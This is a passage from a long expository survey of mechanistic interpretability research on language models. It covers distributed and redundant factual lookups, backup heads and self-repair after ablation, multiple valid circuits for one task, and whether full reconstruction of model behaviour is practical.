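The athletes' lookup took five layers, and other lookups also proceed in stages. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* gives the example of "Diana, Princess of Wales", whose vector in the first two layers still represents Wales, the country. The paper attributes the gradual process to today's models lacking a built-in lookup operation, and proposes adding a lookup table.

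Distributed lookups are easy to confuse with redundant ones. A lookup is distributed if it needs several layers together, so that losing any one of them makes the answer wrong. It is redundant if the model can complete it in several ways, so that losing one of them still leaves the model able to answer. A distributed lookup needs only one explanation, though a long one, while a redundant lookup may need several.

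Hochman and colleagues measured both properties in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 facts per model. They first looked for the earliest layer after which the vector for a fact's subject needs no more processing. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze Merkel's vector at one layer, fed this copy to all later layers, and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, that layer was 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

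Next, they searched for the layers responsible for the answer. They passed Merkel's original embedding directly to a later layer and gave the skipped layers the activations for Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still output "German", it did not need the skipped layers. The search always takes the longest jump that works. In their illustration, jumping to layer 5 fails but jumping to layer 4 works, so the search restarts from the output of layer 4 and next jumps to layer 8. The result is a path of layers that together suffice for the answer.

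| Average per fact | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the first path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Facts whose first path skips a layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80% | 83% |
| Steps in the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The first two rows concern how the lookup is distributed across layers. Nearly every fact needed more than one layer, which agrees with the connections between layers that the Google DeepMind team found in Pythia. Paths in Qwen commonly skipped layers, but two thirds of those in Llama used every layer up to the point where the vector was ready. The finished vector was often not enough by itself. When the researchers gave it to all the later layers but used the other person's activations before that point, the answer was wrong for 45% of the facts in Llama and 56% in Qwen.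 Later tokens had evidently been reading partial results from earlier layers.

Factual recall is also spread across layers in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps rather than writing strictly from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that no single MLP layer had a causal effect above about 0.03, while MLP layers 1 to 8 together reached 0.78, or 0.94 with the first attention layer added. The paper also gives a reason for caution about older tracing maps. Restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time produced a second peak in the later layers, but this peak vanished when the researchers tested one layer at a time. Meng and colleagues' method also often restores several neighbouring layers together.

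The last three rows of the table are the evidence for redundancy. To find a second path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search but let it continue to the end of the model. For about a third of the facts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still gave the right answer. Their search covers only a small share of the possible combinations, so many more paths may exist.

But the researchers saw the second paths only when they interfered with the model, so they cannot tell whether the deeper layers also process the subject this way in an ordinary run or merely could. The location of these paths also depended on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's own earlier vector instead of the activations for Gates, the second path in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average, almost four layers later than before.

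Hochman and colleagues think their results may explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing. If a model computes a fact in several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any step that the computation depends on, wherever the information came from. This explanation requires only that the computation is spread over several steps. Redundant paths create a different problem. An analyst could describe the first path correctly and predict that the model will fail without it, but the model could still answer "German" by using another path.

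## Backup components and the limits of removal experiments

Redundant paths like the ones Hochman and colleagues found make removal experiments hard to interpret, because other parts may compensate for the one removed. A well-known case involves completing sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", which should end with "Mary".

### The circuit that finds "Mary"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes these sentences. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144, that follows a simple strategy: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

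- Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- Induction heads, working at the second "John", find that copied information and produce another signal that the name is a repeat.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") bring these signals to the last position, where they make later heads attend less to "John".
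- Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.
- Negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.
- Backup name mover heads normally contribute little, but they raise the logit of "Mary" once the name movers are gone.

The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also lowered the logit of "Google" in Ortu and colleagues' prompts about the iPhone. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

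If the model relies on detecting repeats, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time.

The researchers found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but its lead fell by only 5%. Other heads now raised the right name, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest as backups. Four of these had behaved much like name movers before the ablation, on a smaller scale. The negative heads also lowered the right name less than before, and one of them, L10H7, began to raise it.

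*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains why the negative heads weakened. Where these heads attend depends on the name movers' output. When the researchers replaced that output with output from a sentence about other names, the negative heads had no prediction to suppress, so they attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John" instead of singling out the right name.

### When either of two parts is enough

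Suppose a model gives one answer a lead of 5 logits over another, and two parts, A and B, produce that lead. In one version, either part can produce the whole lead alone. In the other, A always adds 3 logits and B always adds 2.

| Parts removed | Lead if either part is enough | Lead if the parts are additive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, an analyst who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the second, the single removals cause drops of 3 and 2 logits, and their sum correctly predicts the drop of 5 when both parts are removed.

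There are only $n$ ways to remove one of $n$ parts, but $2^n$ subsets to remove (counting the empty one), so the gap grows quickly with the number of parts. If the parts' effects simply add up, the $n$ single removals predict the result of removing any subset. If any one of the parts is enough, removing fewer than all $n$ has no effect, and only removing all of them shows that they matter. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets of all sizes.

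The problem therefore does not arise for parts whose effects add, provided the analyst measures logits and not probabilities. For example, the S-inhibition heads send one signal about the position of the repeated name and another about which name it is. Wang and colleagues approximated the model's lead as $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$, where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the normal lead.

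Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that restoring parts one at a time to a damaged model can reveal some of what single removals miss. But if a behaviour needs any two of three parts, both tests would miss all three, because removing one leaves the two it needs, and restoring one to a model with none of them is not enough. Restoring a dormant backup's normal activation also has little effect, because that activation did almost nothing in the intact model.

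Redundancy also affects algorithms that search for circuits by pruning one connection at a time. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that any one of several connections may be dispensable as long as the others remain. Such an algorithm therefore has to keep some and discard others, and small differences in the input can determine which.

### Completeness and minimality

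Because of the backups, Wang and colleagues did not consider faithfulness a sufficient test of a circuit. Write $F$ for the average lead of the right name, $M$ for the whole model, $C$ for the circuit, and $M \setminus K$ for the model with the parts in $K$ ablated. A circuit is complete if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of its parts. The circuit must match the model both when intact and after the same damage.

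In the example where either part is enough, a circuit consisting of A alone has a lead of 5, the same as the model, so it looks perfectly faithful. But removing A reduces the circuit's lead to 0, while the model's lead stays at 5 because of B. This gap of 5 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

Minimality is the requirement that a circuit contain no irrelevant parts. For every part $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other parts in the circuit such that

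$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, removing $v$ has to matter at least after some other removal. A and B both pass, since each becomes essential once the other is gone.

The lead in Wang and colleagues' full circuit was 0.46 below the model's 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the less complete explanation. Only the full circuit passed tests in which the researchers removed random sets of parts or whole classes of heads.

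But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers searched for damaging ones by adding one head at a time, each chosen to make the gap as large as possible. They found gaps of up to 3.09 logits in the full circuit, nearly as large as the model's original lead, so the circuit was far from complete. The subsets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them. Every head was relevant enough to meet the minimality criterion, although for some the effect was only about 1% of the original lead.

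### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar compensation in factual recall. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts from CounterFact and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared the change in the top answer's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit.

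For most prompts and layers, the replacement lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though it also deprived later layers of information. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

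Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The model in this study was trained without dropout and still had backups, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

### Repair without a repairing part

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the drop in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

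Rushing and Nanda concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied enormously between tokens, and removing a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain all these results.

Some of the repair occurred even when no later head or neuron could respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything else counts for more. If nothing but this rescaling follows the head, the change in a token's logit is

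$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d,$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

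Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they also describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They treat the estimate as a rough guide because the percentages were often extreme and they had to cap them between 0 and 100.

Another source of repair was anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although no other component has taken over the head's function. In Llama-7B, the neuron that did most to offset the loss of one head made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. This neuron differed between prompts, so an analyst could not make a single list of repairing neurons that held for every prompt.

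### Measuring the response directly

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) later separated these sources of repair more carefully in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they removed the ten most important name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the lead. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, changes in other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and rescaling for 0.14.

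They then compared six Pythia models after removing heads with similar total contributions. In a second version of the experiment, they held the main backup heads and the suppressing heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond. Three of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with these heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
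| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 (a rise) | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the heads would appear to do nothing in a removal experiment. In the largest, about two thirds of their lost contribution reached the output. The largest model's backups still responded, but the net repair was smaller, partly because the model had much less suppression to release. This trend comes from one task and models of up to 12 billion parameters, so self-repair may not fade with size in general.

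In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find backups without testing every subset. The analyst removes a known set of main parts, then checks which other parts have become more important than they were in the intact model. This takes about two runs per candidate. They also proved that checking again after the removal can be necessary, because while the main parts work, a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when removed.

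With GPT-2 small's three name movers removed, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. A circuit without backups differed from the model by 0.47 logits in its response to losing the name movers, and adding the method's top eight heads reduced that gap to 0.24. But the method depends on knowing the main parts first. Its scores agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

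### A real mechanism or an artefact?

A model never loses a head in normal use, so its ability to compensate for the loss is surprising. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can create combinations of activations that no input would produce, so some apparent repair may just be erratic behavior in a state the model was never trained for.

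Rescaling is clearly a side effect, but it explains only part of the backup heads' increase in importance. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the heads kept about 80% of that increase.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether backups switch on in response to damage. They asked four models to judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement, which kept each neuron within its usual range. Of the 81 downstream neurons and other directions they tested, 68 changed roughly linearly, 52 of them opposite to the signal. Lines fitted to three settings predicted two others with a typical error of 9% of the range. A backup that switches on should instead stay flat until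 the signal is nearly gone and then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name circuit followed this pattern. "Opposition" is slightly misleading, because it covers any part that contributes more as the signal weakens, including parts that already favour the right answer. Gong and colleagues report that GPT-2's backup heads together already added 0.57 logits to the right name's lead before the name movers were removed, and added 1.68 afterwards.

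In this study, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures could both be right, because deleting a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while reversing a neuron's signal does not necessarily do so.

Layers also counteract one another without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer has just added. Doubling the previous layer's output strengthened the reversal, and removing that output led some layers to add in its direction instead. GPT-2 does not show reversal between neighbouring layers, so this pattern cannot explain the backups in the name circuit.

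Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects the errors that remain. If a name mover has not copied the name, a later head that can copy it does so. As evidence, GPT-2's backup heads began copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But the explanation does not fit every component, since the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads, for example.

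The compensation is therefore real, but it probably comes from components responding as they normally do to an altered input. There is little evidence that models have components that serve only as backups. A description of how a model processes ordinary text could omit a backup that was inactive on all such text. GPT-2's backup heads can't be omitted on those grounds, because Rushing and Nanda found that they also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed.

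## Whether a task has a single circuit

Researchers have found more than one circuit for many tasks, although they usually speak of *the* circuit for a task. The model may use several mechanisms for the task, or it may use one mechanism that several circuits describe equally well. Researchers often haven't shown which explanation is right.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can list the possible explanations and test them all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks that compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

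They started with the network's parts. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that always gave the right answer, then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They also searched in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps in every interchange intervention.

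One circuit can have two interpretations, as in a hypothetical network with two hidden neurons. The first neuron adds the inputs. The second subtracts 0.5 from the same sum and replaces negative results with zero.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output (3 × first − 4 × second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

An analyst who reads a neuron as a gate has to decide which of its three values count as 1. If the middle and highest values count, the neuron is an OR gate. If only the highest counts, it is an AND gate. With the first neuron as OR and the second as AND, the network computes "at least one input, but not both". Swapping the two labels gives the same formula and still fits every row of the truth table, but then the first neuron, instead of the second, detects that both inputs are 1.

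In the trained network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. In the second search, they found 159 ways to match the two formulas to the neurons, including perfect matches for both.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

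The test in the first search is easy to pass, however. XOR has only four possible inputs and is one of only sixteen functions of two binary inputs, so a piece of the network could pass by chance, whatever it does in the intact network. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network, but that network also only had to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The counts therefore measure how many descriptions pass the tests, not how many mechanisms a network contains.

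### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, using the sentences about Mary and John. They searched for a small set of connections that could rank the right name first with all other connections set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections.

This produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both ranked the right name first every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. After twenty searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

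Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task at the same time in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which matter mainly after damage. Their removal test casts doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, 1,193 of the second circuit's connections and the rest of the model stayed in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept working. Both circuits may depend on the 96 connections they share, in which case they are not independent.

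A circuit can also work differently alone than it does inside the model. Chen and colleagues found a circuit with only three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to attention head L10H7, then to the output. In the intact model, L10H7 attends to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers its logit. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably attends to every word equally and lowers all their logits. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the logit for "John" would fall more and the circuit would choose "Mary", though GPT-2 doesn't normally solve the task this way.

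### Different circuits for the same computation

Makou and colleagues tested more directly whether different circuits imply different computations. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten others, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the sixth word next. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition, with three sets of prompts for each. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

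Circuits differed between rare and common words, but also between words of the same frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. When the researchers took connections found in only one band and added them to those common to all conditions, accuracy on other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band the added connections came from. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits.

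A method that never detects different mechanisms would have produced the same result, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or use a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

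This is good evidence that the Pythia models copy rare and common words in the same way and that the search produces a different description of this one mechanism each time. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. However, the method treats a connection as the same at every token position, so it could miss mechanisms that use the same connections at different positions.

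Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits hides these differences. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any part in the circuit, even those the search rejected. Keeping them all raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### Degeneracy in biology

Makou and colleagues compare the interchangeable circuits to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different elements perform the same function. In the genetic code, for example, several triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. Redundancy in the narrow sense, by contrast, means having identical copies, like two kidneys.

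The comparison is useful only if one remembers that biological degeneracy is a property of the organism. A geneticist who finds two triplets for one amino acid has found two real things, not two descriptions of one thing. Makou and colleagues accordingly distinguish three reasons why circuits may differ:

- The search is unstable and returns different connections when researchers repeat it under the same conditions.
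- Several small circuits can reproduce the behaviour equally well.
- The model itself contains several independent pathways for the task.

Only the third is degeneracy in the biological sense. Makou and colleagues have direct evidence for the first two and consider the third possible but unproven. To prove it, researchers would have to remove one circuit and find that another maintains the behaviour, then remove both and find that the behaviour stops. Chen and colleagues' pair of circuits did not pass the first half of this test.

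### One circuit for two mechanisms

A search can also make the opposite error and merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, the prompt lists several boxes and their contents, and the model has to name the object in a certain box. They extracted circuits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, always keeping the top 5% of connections, and measured each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks.

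| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

(A negative score means that the circuit did worse than the model with every connection ablated.)

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Almost all of its connections (98%) came from one or both of the single-task circuits, so it is a combination of the two rather than a mechanism common to both tasks. A researcher who mistook the mixture of tasks for a single task would have seen a high score and no sign of a problem.

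The same could happen within an ordinary task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by putting two or three people in the sentence about names, and tested whether a circuit for one variant worked on another. Among 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

The 86 one-way transfers are weak evidence of different mechanisms. For instance, a circuit for adding three numbers could also add two, but a circuit for adding two failed on three, as one would expect if longer sums only need more of the same components. Makou and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in their largest model, where circuits for rare words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached 72% on rare ones. The computation seemed to be the same, and they attribute the difference to the larger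 size of the rare-word circuits.

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are more convincing evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for different inputs, at least in part. Four involved sentences about names and three involved entity binding. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer between entity-binding circuits also weakened as the queried items got further apart in the list, which fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that position matters more at the ends of a list than in the middle.

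Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding one circuit per group. The sorting largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs, but the resulting circuits specialised clearly in only four, and random groups gave some separation in two. For the other 129 pairs, the sorted groups were not consistently better than random ones.

### Whole layers or single neurons

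The answer also depends on what counts as a part. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters for six tasks, including addition, sentences about names and school science questions. For each prompt, they selected the most important 10% of parts, then defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual neurons.

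| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's selected parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The larger parts recur across prompts, but also across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP layers. The neurons are much more task-specific, but few of them matter for most prompts within a task.

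Neither result shows how many mechanisms a model has. Some neurons in an MLP layer could serve addition and others science questions. The heuristics Nikankin and colleagues describe would lead neurons to recur rarely, since a neuron for results from 150 to 180 doesn't contribute to most sums. But neurons could also recur rarely if many did the same job and the scoring method picked different ones each time.

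The circuit found for a task depends on the scoring method. When Li and Subramani used two scoring methods on the same task, the resulting circuits of heads and MLP layers overlapped by only 23% on average. With one of these methods, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

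If circuits are poor guides to whether two explanations are equivalent, researchers need another test. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible model, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation that does not require stating either interpretation.

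They start with two models and make variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then compare the internal representations of two variants of the first model with each other and with those of a variant of the second. If both models use the same algorithm, the two variants of the first model should be the closer pair only about half the time. The same comparison starting from the second model completes a round. If variants of the same model are closer $s$ times in $n$ rounds, the score is

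$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right| .$$

If the models use different algorithms, variants of the same model are always closer to each other, so $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If they use the same algorithm, $s$ is about $n$ and the score is about 1.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Across 600 variants, models with the same algorithm scored high with one another. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. On sentences about names, GPT-2 models averaged 0.73 with one another and Pythia models averaged 0.92, but the average between the two families was only 0.13, consistent with earlier findings that they use different circuits.

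This procedure offers a way to recognise when different circuits implement the same algorithm, but it compares whole models and does not count the mechanisms inside a single model. It also assumes that researchers can identify parts outside the circuit that don't matter. If a task has several valid circuits, a part outside one may belong to another, so researchers must largely solve the problem before the procedure can help with it.

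### When rival explanations are harmless

One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that people may need an explanation only to predict and control a model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions. If two circuits likewise predicted the same result for every intervention, people could use whichever was more convenient.

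*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) offers a case that supports this reply. Yavuz studied two-step questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to its villain, Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This switched the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

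In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. The pattern would be explained if the neurons' effects simply add up. For example, if each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by one logit, any four can overcome a lead of 3.5, and 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. A lead of 7.5 takes eight neurons to overcome, and 12 neurons can't contain two separate groups of eight.

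The rival subsets then fit a single account in which the neurons' effects add up. With the sum scaled down somewhat, this account explained 84% to 90% of the variation among subsets. An analyst who reported only one group of four neurons would have left out part of it.

The reply fails when the rival readings agree only on the tests that someone has run. Both readings of the invented XOR network fit every ordinary input, but changing a neuron's value directly can distinguish them. Suppose both inputs are 0, but an analyst sets the first neuron to 1, the value it would have if one input were 1. The output is then 3 × 1 − 4 × 0 = 3, well above the 0 that the network gives when the answer is 0. The output should rise if the first neuron is the OR gate. If it is the AND gate, its old and new values both mean 0, so the output should not have risen, and that reading is wrong.

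More interventions can therefore rule out some rival explanations, but the usual tests don't rule out all of them. Each of the 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed every interchange intervention on the neurons it included. An explanation predicts nothing about neurons it leaves out, so two explanations can both get perfect scores without predicting the same result for any particular intervention.

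*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes much of the problem for causal methods to overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each sufficient for the behaviour. A circuit containing only one of these mechanisms reproduces the model's answers but wrongly implies that removing that mechanism will stop the behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, since the rival circuits can be equally simple, so the paper recommends more targeted interventions.

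Rival circuits in language models may not be interchangeable, even though Makou and colleagues' circuits were. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits did not do the same job. Someone who has to file an explanation with a regulator could therefore report a materially different circuit depending on choices that seemed equally reasonable.

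## The argument that full reconstruction is impractical, premise by premise

Even if any one of several rival explanations would do, researchers would still have to produce one that is complete. The findings so far suggest an argument that they cannot afford to do this for language models:

1. A full reconstruction of a behaviour is a complete, human-readable and tested account of the mechanisms behind it.
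2. Language models perform even simple tasks with many mechanisms.
3. Leaving out some of these mechanisms leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.
4. Finding, testing and writing down all of them would cost more than anyone can pay.

If all four premises are true, full reconstruction is impractical, but not necessarily impossible. A network's weights already describe its computation completely, and researchers can record every intermediate number. The obstacle is the amount of labour, computing power and human attention required, so the conclusion could become false if these became plentiful enough.

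The cost has four parts:

- Discovery: finding the mechanisms in the first place.
- Testing: checking that each description is right and that no mechanism is missing.
- Length: the size of the finished account.
- Grasp: the effort a person needs to understand the account and make predictions from it.

A behaviour can be easy to reverse-engineer in one respect and hard in another. A list of 1,500 athletes' sports takes up less than 300 bytes, but Google DeepMind's researchers worked for months without discovering how Pythia's early layers look up the sports. For arithmetic, a program could label most of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation, but nobody can keep 3,200 rules in mind while predicting an answer.

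### How complete and how readable?

Many researchers don't want a complete account of a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by a large group from the field, describes the purpose of understanding a network's mechanisms as achieving concrete scientific and engineering goals. An engineer who wants to know why a model prefers one name to another can stop once that question is answered, so the argument doesn't apply to such work. It applies to the researchers whom Barez and colleagues call ambitious, who believe that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures.

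The effort required also depends on how short the account has to be. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) set a very high standard in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they reason, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They compare language models to other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of single neurons.

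A paragraph is an unreasonable limit, however. The documentation of an operating system is much longer, and engineers still use it because they can read the part they need. The comparison with the weather also applies less well to the difficulty of discovering the mechanisms than to the length of their description. Researchers routinely record a language model's activations and rerun the model with one of them changed, whereas meteorologists can't record every molecule in the atmosphere or rerun yesterday's weather with one molecule changed.

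A network's size is also a poor guide to the length of its explanation. The modular-addition network had more than 200,000 weights, yet a formula with five fitted numbers predicted its answers. But a language model has also memorised a great many facts that follow no rule, and an account that predicts its answers has to list them. So Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a complete account of a whole model would be enormous, though this doesn't settle whether researchers could write one for a single behaviour such as two-digit addition.

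### Why the number of mechanisms matters less than it seems

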